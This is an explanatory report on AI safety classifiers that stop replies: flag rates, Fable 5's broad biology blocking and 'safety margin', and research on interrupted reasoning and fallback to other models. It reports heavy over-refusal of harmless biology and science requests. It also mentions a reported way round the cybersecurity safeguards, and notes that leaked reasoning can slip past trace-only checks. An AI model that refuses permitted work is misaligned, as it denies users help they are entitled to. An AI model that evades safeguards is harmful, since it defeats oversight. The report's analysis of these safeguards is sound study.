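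Azure's asynchronous filter can return its last result after the model's normal end signal, as it does in Microsoft's example of a harmless reply to "What is color?". An application that closes the connection at the end signal would never receive the filter result for the final part of the reply.

A stop can also carry the wrong label, if one user's account is correct. In *Why does the chat completion API response stop early*, Eley (2024) reported that replies from a GPT-4 model on Azure ended early but were labelled as finishing normally when the asynchronous filter was on. A program could not have told them from complete answers. With the default filter, the replies were complete. The problem appeared only when the model was drawing on the user's own documents, so the filter may not have been the sole cause.

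In *Guidance on using Model Armor with streaming enabled*, a developer reports that Model Armor blocked parts of a streamed reply but later text kept coming, which left a gap in the middle. Checking a reply chunk by chunk doesn't prevent such gaps unless the application ends the reply the first time a chunk is blocked. Readers might overlook the gap, and the missing text could have contained a condition or a "not" that changed the meaning of what followed.

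Each report comes from a single developer, so they don't establish how common these faults are. Microsoft charges for the request and for every token generated before the filter stops the reply, even if the stop was unjustified.

### Flag rates on live traffic

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, or about one request in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a flag rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, for their successor in production between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026.

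Anthropic measured the lower figure in a shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the classifiers scored real requests and replies without affecting what users saw. This method tests classifiers on ordinary use without annoying anyone, but it can't measure how users respond to a stop. In live use, someone whose harmless request is stopped may rephrase it several times and set off the classifier each time.

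The new design also achieved less than the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues built a newer version of the old design and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This version flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system's 0.05% was only about a third lower. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needed much less computation and was more resistant to attack. Most of the drop from 0.38% probably came from retuning, newer models or differences in measurement.

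Even a well-measured flag rate is not a false alarm rate, because it includes correct stops. If h is the share of requests that lead to harmful replies, r the share of those replies that the classifier stops, and a its false alarm rate, then

flag rate = h·r + (1 − h)·a

Suppose one request in 10,000 leads to a harmful reply and the classifier stops 90% of these. Correct stops then make up 0.009 percentage points of the 0.05% flag rate, and false alarms make up the other 0.041. If harmful requests are much rarer than that, nearly every stop is a mistake. In either case, the false alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%, because harmful requests are a small share of traffic. But a low flag rate doesn't show how much harm the classifier misses, since a classifier that was switched off would have a flag rate of zero.

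### Requests and sessions

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the rate of 0.05% per request, although it is up to a hundred times higher. If each request has an independent chance p of being flagged, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 0.05% per request, a coding session of 100 requests has a 4.9% chance of at least one flag. If sessions contained only five requests, flags in 5% of sessions would imply a rate of about 1% per request.

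Converting between the per-request and per-session rates would require knowing the distribution of session lengths and roughly how flags cluster. A user working on a sensitive subject may trigger ten flags in one session, which count as ten flagged requests but only one flagged session. The two figures also cover different subjects. The 0.05% is for classifiers that detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Fable 5's safeguards also covered cybersecurity.

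Fortune (2026) reports a third figure, on yet another basis. Anthropic estimated that a separate restriction on using Fable 5 to develop advanced language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first, users saw no notice when the restriction was applied. Anthropic later apologised, decided to make it visible, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Users are unlikely to report mistaken interventions they can't see, so complaints would have been a poor guide to the error rate before that change.

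### How small errors add up

The formula for sessions also applies to repeated checks within one reply. If a classifier checks a harmless reply 1,000 times, and each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, it has a 9.5% chance of stopping the reply. For a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, checked at every token, the chance is 63%. To stop no more than 0.05% of harmless 1,000-token replies, the classifier could raise at most one false alarm in about two million checks.

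Real checks are correlated, which usually makes the total much smaller. The text a classifier reads at token 501 includes everything it read at token 500, so the two scores tend to be close. A harmless lesson on how viruses spread may also keep the scores high for hundreds of tokens, while a pasta recipe never raises them.

Suppose 1% of harmless replies concern sensitive subjects and have a 1% chance of a false alarm at each check, while the other 99% never cause one. The average chance per check is still 0.01%, but over 1,000 checks the classifier now stops only about 1% of all harmless replies, including almost every one on a sensitive subject. The overall rate is lower, but people who work on those subjects can hardly use the service, and asking again is unlikely to help them.

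Anthropic's tests give some evidence of this unevenness. Cunningham and colleagues set their probe and their separate classifiers to flag the same share of WildChat conversations, 0.1%. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

Smoothing, which averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, removes isolated errors but does little about sustained ones. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and a single token's score crosses the threshold by mistake 0.01% of the time. If the errors were independent, an average over 16 tokens would almost never cross it. If they have a correlation of 0.9, meaning they rise and fall nearly together, the average still crosses it about 0.005% of the time, which is half the single-token rate.

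Averaging also delays justified stops. If the logit jumps from −4 to 4 when harm begins, a 16-token average doesn't pass a threshold of 0 until the ninth harmful token. A service that shows text as it is generated will have sent all nine by then.

### The biology classifiers on Claude Fable 5

An overall rate can differ greatly from the rate in one field, as results for Fable 5 show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, includes results from Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful tasks. Around the time of the model's launch, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. According to the article, the classifiers screened each request before it reached Fable 5, so these were mostly refusals at the start, not cuts in the middle of a reply.

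When Fable 5's classifiers refused a request in Vals AI's tests, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The combined score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 93.18%. Counting refusals as failures lowered it to 55.56%, so the classifiers must have refused more than a third of the questions. The same change lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

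Other testers found rates between these extremes. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of them. Together, these results show that the same classifiers can go almost unnoticed or make a model almost unusable, depending on what a person asks. They don't measure how often the public would see false alarms, because the testers chose the questions.

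Anthropic intended the biology classifiers to be this broad. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explains that it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and expected many false positives. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and harmful requests in biology can look much like legitimate ones. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. The developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic judged that building a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer and delayed the whole model.

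Anthropic calls the probably harmless requests that it chooses to block a "safety margin". Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which deals mainly with cybersecurity, describes Fable 5's margin as much larger than in any earlier launch. One advantage of the margin is that a user who gets slightly past the classifier may reach only probably harmless material. The disadvantage is that it blocks some ordinary questions, such as a patient's request for help with a laboratory result.

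In August 2026, Anthropic released a narrower biology classifier. To build it, the company rewrote its list of permitted and forbidden content to describe harmless uses in more detail, sought comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Health questions, biology lessons and clinical work benefited most. Fable 5 continued to hand over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

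The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is strong evidence that the original classifier blocked a great deal of harmless use. It is weaker evidence about safety, because it doesn't show how much harmful content the new classifier misses. Anthropic did check that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% figure also counts both correct and mistaken fallbacks, so it doesn't measure the change in the false alarm rate.

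Five weeks before the biology update, Anthropic had instead made its cybersecurity classifier stricter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The new classifier blocked their technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the extra false alarms came from an effort to block help that was already available elsewhere. A flag rate measured on Fable 5 in June would have been out of date for programmers by July and for biologists by August.

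### A legal duty to stop generating

In China, stopping a reply became a legal duty in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July, effective 15 August. Under Article 14 as issued, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation and transmission and removing it. It must also correct the problem by means such as further training the model, and report it to the authorities.

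The duty under Article 14 begins when the provider discovers illegal content. The article sets no limit in seconds or tokens and does not expressly require providers to check every reply as it streams. A provider could discover illegal content through a streaming classifier, a check on the finished text or a user's complaint, but only the streaming classifier could catch it while the reply was still being generated.

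The article mentions transmission and removal separately, which matters for services that show text before checking it. Bedrock's asynchronous mode blocks the chunks that follow a violation, but the application still has the earlier text. A provider using a similar system in China would probably also have to delete what the user had already received. The measures prohibit incitement to subvert state power as well as material such as violent or obscene content, so a classifier built to comply would have to judge political speech, where a few words of context can change what a sentence means.

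## What happens to a model's reasoning when it is cut off?

A classifier or a length limit can stop a model while it is still writing its reasoning trace, before it starts the visible answer. The unfinished trace may already point to an answer, right or wrong. Researchers test this by cutting a trace at a chosen point and making the model answer from what it has written so far.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, give a simple example. They told Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, that Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and asked how old Allen will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. The model's full trace ran to 1,060 tokens, and they asked for an answer at seven points along it:

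| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The first two answers give Allen's current age, 99, without adding the ten years. The next two are wrong in other ways. A cut at token 384 still produces a wrong answer, but from token 512 onwards the answer is right, and the second half of the trace only confirms it. A reader couldn't tell that the earlier answers are wrong by looking at them, since each is a plain number like the right one.

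### Three kinds of interruption

Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, ran the broadest set of experiments of this kind. They let a model finish its reasoning on a problem, cut the saved trace after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, inserted an interruption and let the model continue from there. For each kind of interruption i and cut point X they measured

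A(X) = Pr[ a′ = a* | X, i ]

which is the chance that the answer after the interruption, a′, matches the correct answer, a*. They also counted the tokens the model wrote after the cut.

The main tests used Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2. All three are open models, because the method requires editing a trace midway, which commercial services don't allow. The problems came from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition-style mathematics), the 2024 and 2025 AIME (a hard American school competition) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

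The researchers interrupted the model in three ways. First, they forced an answer by inserting the marker that normally ends the reasoning trace. In a stricter version, they also started the answer in the required format, so the model only had to fill it in. Second, they told the model that the user wanted an answer as soon as possible, but let it go on reasoning. Third, they gave the model new information that corrected the problem itself. To do this, they changed details of each problem, gave the model the changed version, and sent a correction partway through that restored the original.

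When models were forced to answer at the point where they were cut off, later cuts mostly gave higher accuracy. Magistral was a partial exception, as it sometimes did slightly better when cut off than when left to finish. On the AIME, cuts did the most harm on problems of middling difficulty, which a model could solve but needed time for. They had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest traces, and little on those with the longest, which the models usually got wrong anyway.

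### Reasoning leakage

Models often kept reasoning after their reasoning trace was closed. When the trace was cut early on hard problems, they continued working in the visible answer, making it up to ten times longer than usual. Wu and colleagues call this reasoning leakage.

In one programming task, the model had to decide for each road on a map whether closing it would lengthen the shortest route. When forced to answer, it began an ordinary program, then filled the comments with dozens of lines that proposed a rule, tried it on an example and rejected it. One comment reads "So I'm stuck again." The model settled on a rule with two conditions, but they are the same condition with the terms rearranged. The program would therefore mark a road as essential even when another route was equally short.

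The stricter forced answer shortened replies to mathematics problems and made them less accurate. It had little effect on programming, where the model can reason in code comments whatever the format.

When forced to answer early, small models sometimes answered first and reasoned afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, had to work out Caroline's age, given that she is three times as old as Ben, Ben is twice as old as Chris, and Chris is 4. It first answered 12, then wrote out the steps, found that Ben is 8 and Caroline is 24, and gave 24 as a second answer. A program that took only the first answer would have got the wrong one.

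Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) independently found the same behaviour in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*. They inserted the end-of-reasoning marker into the traces of four models and counted how often each model later wrote the marker again, a sign that it had kept reasoning after the first one. QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, did this in 23% or 34% of cases, depending on where the cuts fell, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did so in 16% or 28%. The other two did so less than 3% of the time.

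In a closer look at the DeepSeek model, the second marker never appeared when the model had ended its own reasoning. It was rare when the cut removed less than 20% of the trace, but appeared in about 40% of cases when the cut removed more than 90%. The more reasoning a cut removed, the longer the leaked passage tended to be.

Koh and colleagues suspected that the models were giving too little weight to the inserted marker. A language model uses attention scores to decide how much each earlier token influences the next one. The researchers added a constant α to the marker's score:

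new score = old score + α

Attention weights are proportional to the exponential of the score, so α = 4, the value used for the DeepSeek model, multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by e⁴, or about 55. With one method of choosing the cuts, this reduced the share of replies with repeated markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of the answers. Average accuracy rose from 73.3% to 75.1%.

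However, when the researchers suppressed the leaked reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on the 99 MATH-500 problems where the model had gone on reasoning after the cut. Leakage delays the answer, but it partly makes up for the reasoning that the cut removed.

### Panic

The request to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but it lowered accuracy by up to 30% on the AIME and the programming tasks, mostly because models stopped reasoning almost at once. Wu and colleagues call this "panic", using the word for a pattern in the text without implying that the model has feelings. They count a reply as panic when the model ends its reasoning trace after using less than 1% of the space it has left. In a sample of 50 replies, this rule agreed with human judgement 90% of the time.

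GPT-OSS-20B showed the pattern most strongly. On the AIME, it panicked in 27% of cases when the request came a tenth of the way through the trace, 31% at three tenths, 19% at halfway and 5% near the end. On the programming tasks, the rate stayed between 5% and 8%.

In one example, Jen picks four numbers from ten in a lottery and wins a prize if at least two match the four drawn. GPT-OSS had to find the chance that she won the grand prize, given that she won something. Before the interruption, it had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and one wins the grand prize, which makes the chance 1/115. When told to hurry, the model wrote that it had everything it needed and repeated the calculation correctly until the last line, where it wrote 1/105. The trace already contained all the necessary reasoning, so the model lost only the chance to check its division.

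A request near the end of a trace could also backfire by making some models write more than they would have without it, because they had almost finished and used tokens dealing with the request itself.

### New information and self-doubt

Corrections to the problem reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60% when they arrived late, after the model had based most of its reasoning on the wrong details.

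Many of the failures followed a pattern that Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model's reasoning disputes the correction and continues with the old problem. In one programming task, a jury gives each band a score from 0 to y, and the correction changes the range to 1 to y. The model quoted the correction, went back to the original statement, pointed out the conflict and kept returning to it, even though its instructions had told it to use any updates the user sent. At the 30% cut, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after a correction, though it was rare in GPT-OSS.

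The researchers then added a short passage to the trace after the correction, written in the model's own voice and including the sentence "I have verified that the update is provided by the user." This eliminated the problem on GSM8K and MATH-500 and reduced it on the AIME and the programming tasks. A paraphrase worked equally well. Sending the correction as a new user message, as a person normally would, worked slightly less well than inserting it into the trace with the added passage.

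With the guidance, continuing usually used fewer tokens than starting again. On programming problems, GPT-OSS never used more than 110% of the tokens it needed without a correction, whereas starting again after a correction at the 90% point would take about 190%.

The same difficulty affects models that carry out tasks. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on website tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request midway. The agents often kept acting on the old request or gave answers that didn't fit the new one. An agent may also have changed something on the website before the user interrupted, and new instructions alone don't undo that.

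### Tidier cuts, larger models and shorter traces

Wu and colleagues found the same trends for Qwen3-8B on mathematics, in both forced answers and corrections, when they moved the cuts from arbitrary characters, often in the middle of a word, to the nearest paragraph break. Even a complete paragraph can end on a wrong intermediate result, as the trace about Allen's age might have done at 112.

Larger models were not reliably better. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters, size helped with forced answers mainly on the AIME. The smallest model leaked more and handled corrections poorly, losing up to 75% of its accuracy even on easy problems. But GPT-OSS-120B panicked in 52.8% of cases, compared with 30.7% for GPT-OSS-20B, though it leaked less. One possible reason is that larger models follow instructions more closely, including an instruction to hurry that they would do better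 to interpret loosely. Wu and colleagues found something similar in two DeepSeek models. The larger one shortened its reasoning more and lost a good deal of accuracy on the AIME.

Terse reasoning did not protect Qwen3-8B from the effects of interruption. The researchers tested this with Chain of Draft, a prompt that asks for very brief steps. When the model was forced to answer 30% of the way through its reasoning, its answers were still 1.4 times their normal length on the AIME and 6.3 times on programming. Requests to hurry caused panic in 13.1% of AIME cases, compared with 3.8% for ordinary reasoning.

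These results come from mathematics and programming tasks, each interrupted once. To test a commercial model, GPT-5.4-Mini, the researchers had to switch off its hidden reasoning and have it write its working in the visible reply. All three problems appeared again, but the model performed well below its usual level, so the test is weak evidence of how its hidden reasoning responds to being cut off.

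### Stopping once the answer has settled

Other research cuts reasoning short on purpose, often without making the answer worse. Reasoning models tend to keep checking an answer they have already found. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had first reached its final answer. Early-exit methods try to detect that point, end the reasoning there and prompt the model for its answer.

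The methods differ mainly in the signal they use to decide when to stop. DEER (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*) prompts the model for a trial answer at points where it seems about to change direction, and stops the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high probability. PUMA (Min and colleagues) waits until a reasoning step mostly repeats the one before, then checks that the trial answer is confident and stable. *NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) monitors a small set of the model's internal units that become active when reasoning is about to end. It does not use trial answers.

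*ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method closest to a streaming safety classifier. The method scores every token using the generator's activations. When a score passes 0.5, it goes back to the nearest sentence or line break, discards the tokens after it and adds a short cue for the final answer. Its running memory uses a formula from an earlier streaming safety classifier. Its training labels mark everything up to the end of the first correct solution as useful and everything after it as surplus.

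The developers report the following results:

| Method | Reduction in tokens | Accuracy compared with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DEER (Yang and colleagues) | 19–80%, depending on the model | 0.3–5.0% higher |
| NEAT (Liu and colleagues) | 22–28%, depending on the model | About the same |
| PUMA (Min and colleagues) | 26% on average | About the same |
| ROM (Wang and colleagues) | 28–77%, 45% on average | Same or higher in 22 of 25 tests |

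*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports a similar saving of 29–35% on Qwen3 models with minimal loss. Stopping early can raise accuracy because a model that continues after reaching a correct answer sometimes switches to a wrong one.

Results from other groups are less favorable. When Liu and colleagues ran DEER on Qwen3-8B, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 61.1% to 45.6%. Wang and colleagues in turn ran NEAT on the same model and found that replies were about 6% longer and slightly less accurate than with no intervention. A method's settings evidently matter a good deal, and developers tune their own methods more carefully than their rivals'.

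ROM's gains also depend on what it is compared with. Wang and colleagues limited every reply to 8,192 tokens, including those with "full" reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Qwen3-8B scored 37.9% with full reasoning and 44.6% with ROM. Liu and colleagues let the same model write 9,104 tokens on average, and it scored 57.7%. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but the limit had probably cut short many of the "full" traces that ROM was compared with.

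Dong and colleagues tested early exit against the simplest alternative, which is to give every question the same number of reasoning tokens. They call a question lost if full reasoning answers it correctly and the shortened version doesn't, and require the share of lost questions, R, to stay below a target. The fall in accuracy is then

fall in accuracy = R − G

where G is the share of questions that only the shortened version gets right. With several targets and 15 combinations of model and task, a trained stopping rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. The trained rule was clearly better for some mathematics problems. With a 5% target it saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the budget there, at a cost of 2.4–2.9 points of accuracy compared with full reasoning. For Qwen3-32B on a broad multiple-choice test it saved 14 points less than the budget.

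The guarantee holds only for the kind of question used to set the rule. When the researchers applied a rule to a different task, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 cases.

### Why the timing matters so much

Early exit and the interruptions in Wu and colleagues' experiments both end a reasoning trace and force an answer. Early exit often does no harm, but the interruptions can be very damaging. The difference depends mostly on whether the answer has stopped changing by the time the trace is cut off.

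Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces after every sentence, forced the model to answer each time and recorded its confidence in that answer. Confidence usually rose in one jump. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the largest increase from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and the answer rarely changed afterwards. The researchers call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary.

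They then changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces by up to 5 in either direction. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of cases when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it, even though the later part of the trace often contains phrases that sound like serious rechecking.

The point at which the answer settles varies widely between models. Google's Gemma 4 typically reached it after 13–23% of the reasoning trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. A cut at 30% would usually come after Gemma's answer had settled but before GPT-OSS's had. These figures come only from problems the models couldn't solve without reasoning, and the range might be different for easier ones.

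In the most direct test of timing, Wang and colleagues compared ROM with cuts that kept the same share of the reasoning but ignored its content, using the same cue for the final answer. ROM's cuts raised accuracy by 0.3–9.5 points over full reasoning. Cuts at a fixed position lowered it by 4.8–15.0 points, and cuts at random positions lowered it by 7.2–19.6 points. The gap is therefore due to where the reasoning was cut.

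Stopping as soon as the answer looks stable is risky, as the problem about Allen's age shows. The first two trial answers were both 99, so a rule that requires two matching answers would have ended the reasoning at token 128 with the wrong answer. Min and colleagues tested a method that relies on agreement between successive answers. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it cut token use by 91%, but average accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%. PUMA cut token use by 28% on the same model, with an average accuracy of 82.5%.

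A related danger is cutting off a model just before it corrects itself. An early version of ROM did this in 10 of 15 traces where the model first got the answer wrong and then right. In nearly all of its training examples, the model had been correct at the first attempt, so ROM had learned to treat any second attempt as unnecessary. After the developers added examples of successful correction, ROM cut off only 2 of the 15 too soon.

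Where the cut falls within a sentence matters much less. Without the step back to a sentence or line break, ROM's accuracy on 100 mathematics problems dropped from 90.7% to 89.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Similarly, paragraph breaks didn't help in the interruption experiments.

### From a forced answer to a safety stop

In all these experiments, the model has to give an answer after its reasoning is cut off. A safety stop usually returns no answer, so there is no accuracy to measure, and the losses of 30% and 60% don't describe what safety classifiers do to replies. Leakage, panic and self-doubt can't occur either, because they appear in text the model writes after the interruption.

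The savings from early exit don't carry over to safety stops either. An early-exit method stops the reasoning once the answer has settled, which need not be when a safety classifier detects harm. Cuts made regardless of the state of the reasoning are a closer comparison, although harmful text doesn't appear at random points in a reply.

The findings about the unfinished trace do apply whenever someone uses it. A service might show the user a summary of the reasoning so far, force an answer when the trace reaches a length limit, or pass the trace to another model. In each case, the trace may contain an intermediate result that the model stated confidently but would later have rejected.

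Leakage can undermine a milder safeguard, in which a service responds to a worrying reasoning trace by closing it and asking the model for a brief, safe answer. The model may continue the same reasoning in the visible reply, where the user can read it. A classifier that checked only the trace would miss this, so it would have to check the reply as well.

The idea of a settled answer is harder to apply outside mathematics. Scalena and colleagues point out that long tasks with tools may have no single final answer and perhaps no commitment boundary. A plan, an essay or a script can depend on its ending as much as its beginning, as the administrator's script did. The researchers also warn against relying on early exit for medical, legal or safety-critical questions, because their detector fired too soon in up to 21% of traces on one set of problems.

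## Can a stopped reply or task be taken up again without falling apart?

A safety stop usually leaves the user's request unanswered. The application can resend the request, edit the conversation before resending it, or pass the unfinished reply to another model. Anthropic publishes detailed instructions for all three, which show how much of a stopped reply a later answer can build on.

### Why sending the same request again fails

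When a classifier stops one of Anthropic's models, the response includes the stop reason "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, it usually also includes one of five policy areas: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, or other harms. The policy area is sometimes missing, so Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason instead.

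Sending the request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal. A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the application has to send the whole conversation every time. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that the refused content is therefore still in the history, where it triggers the classifier again. If the administrator types "So 660 years is fine?", the application sends that question with the original request and the 130 tokens that caused the stop, and the classifier may block the answer even though the question is harmless.

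This is why developers have to remove the refused turn, rewrite it or clear the conversation. Only rewriting it, perhaps as a plain question about how long a password should be, keeps the subject without the wording that led to the refusal.

The text that needs changing can be hard to find. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and memory. A user could therefore rewrite their own message several times without changing the file that caused the stop.

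Changing an old message can also make the model lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's newer models can reuse their reasoning from previous turns, but only if everything before that reasoning stays the same, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. If a developer removes a file from the third turn of a twenty-turn conversation, the model keeps the visible messages but can't use any of the reasoning that came after the file. Removing only the latest turn avoids this, because no later reasoning depends on it.

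### Passing the reply to another model

Fallback makes these edits unnecessary, because another model takes over the request. Anthropic sets safeguards for each model according to its capability, so a weaker model may be allowed to answer requests that a stronger one may not. The Claude Fable models currently hand cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. There is no fallback for attempts to extract hidden reasoning. A prompt can set off the classifier for these attempts just by asking the model to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers, and Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt when this happens.

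Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically unless the user turns this off. Developers whose programs call the models through the API have to request this fallback each time.

If the classifier acts before the first model has written anything, the API sends the same request to the second model. The response starts with a marker that names both models, followed by the second model's answer. The user waits longer for the first word because the wait includes the failed attempt, but there is no partial text to deal with.

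A stop partway through a streamed reply takes more steps. Suppose the administrator was using Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback:

1. The classifier stops Fable 5 after "With a stolen copy of the password file, an attacker". The 130 tokens stay on the screen.
2. The API closes that block of text and adds a marker to the stream, with the names of both models and the reason for the switch.
3. The API sends Opus 4.8 the conversation and the 130 tokens.
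4. Opus 4.8 continues from "an attacker", perhaps with "can test billions of passwords a second". The new text arrives in the same stream.
5. A record at the end lists both models and the tokens each one used.

The start of the stream still lists Fable 5 as the model, because the API sent that part before the stop. An application that reads only the first model name will credit the whole reply to the wrong model.

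If the application had asked for the complete reply instead of streaming it, the API would have dropped the 130 tokens, and Opus 4.8 would have answered without seeing them. So the same stop can lead to a reply written by two models or by one, depending on whether the application streams it. A reply by one model is probably less likely to contradict itself, but a user watching a stream has already read the first part.

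When no fallback is set, Anthropic's current documentation gives the opposite advice, telling developers to treat partial text as incomplete and discard it. The two instructions are compatible because a partial reply is worth keeping only if a model will finish it. The administrator's fragment, for example, would lock out the whole staff if someone ran it as it stood. The advice to discard also applies when every fallback model refuses. The API also returns the refusal if the second model is too busy to take the request.

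Developers who write their own retry can choose whether to regenerate the reply or continue it. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a discount code that comes with some refusals and lasts five minutes. A field beside the code shows whether the second model may continue the partial reply. If so, the developer adds the partial reply to the end of the conversation as an unfinished turn, which Opus 4.8 does not normally accept. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes the same choice for Amazon's customers. Bricken and colleagues warn against adding the partial reply as a completed turn, presumably because the model would then treat it as finished.

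The switch usually lasts beyond the reply. For about an hour, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model if they allow fallback, which avoids a refusal on every turn. Anthropic's apps also stay on the Opus model until the user changes back. Changing back may cause another stop because the original request is still in the conversation. One false alarm can leave a user with a weaker model for the rest of a conversation, even for questions on other subjects.

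### What the second model does not receive

In automatic fallback during a stream, the second model receives only the text of the partial reply. The other parts stay in the record, and developers have to sort them before the next turn:

| Part of the interrupted reply | Passed to the second model? | What to do on the next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Visible text | Yes | Keep |
| The first model's reasoning | No | Drop |
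| Call to a tool that the developer runs | No | Drop |
| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs, with its result | No | Keep |
| Call to a tool that Anthropic runs, without a result | No | Drop |

A program can't use a half-written tool call. A model calls a tool by writing an instruction in JSON, a format in which every quotation mark and bracket has to be closed. A call to save the administrator's script might stop at `{"file": "reset.sh", "content": "lock every account`, which a program can't parse because the closing marks are missing. Adding them would make matters worse, since the call would then run and save a script that locks the accounts and never unlocks them.

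The first model's reasoning doesn't carry over either. According to Anthropic, none of the permitted fallback models can read it, so the API leaves it out. If the conversation later returns to the first model, that model can read its reasoning from earlier turns again, provided the application has kept it.

The second model therefore has to continue a text without access to the plan behind it. Fable 5's reasoning might have set out the whole reply to the administrator, including the comparison of two kinds of attack and the commands that unlock the accounts. Opus 4.8 would receive the figure of 660 years, a command that locks every account and half a sentence about a stolen file. The missing comparison is easy to infer from the half sentence. But the visible text may not mention the reset links, so Opus 4.8 would have to infer that the accounts are still locked.

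Opus 4.8 might have added nothing about stolen files if the stop had come one line earlier. If Fable 5 had been writing the script through a tool call, Opus 4.8 would have received none of it.

The same rule withholds the results of any web searches the first model ran during the reply, so the second model may have to build on a sentence that reports a finding without seeing its source. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's instructions, the API avoided this problem in June 2026 by returning the refusal if tools like web search had already run. The current version doesn't include that exception. Developers who continue a reply themselves can pass on completed searches along with the text.

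A reply can't be continued if the request required a fixed output format, so the second model has to start again. Any searches or programs that Anthropic's tools had already run may then run again, at the developer's expense. Repeating a search does little harm, but a program that changes a file could change it twice.

### Long tasks that change models partway

An AI agent working on a long task makes a separate request to the model at each step. The classifier may block the request at step 40 before the model writes anything, so a task can change models in the middle even if no reply is ever cut off. The second model then receives the files and the record of the first 39 steps.

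*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a benchmark of more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, developed with over 250 industry experts. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that classifiers flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology, and Opus 4.8 took over during the task. The switch was easy to miss because the software recorded it in a separate log and not in the answer.

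The evaluators reported separate scores for tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and for tasks that changed models:

| | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, tasks it completed alone | 22.8% |
| Fable 5, tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% |
| Fable 5, composite score | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5, compared with the composite score | 24.0% |

The diverted tasks were different tasks and may have been harder, so the 5.2-point difference between the first two rows doesn't measure how much switching lowers scores. The scores also don't come from a simple split of one set of tasks. If 35% of tasks had scored 17.6% and the rest 22.8%, the composite would have been 21.0%. Newer models have done much better, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark with 38.2%.

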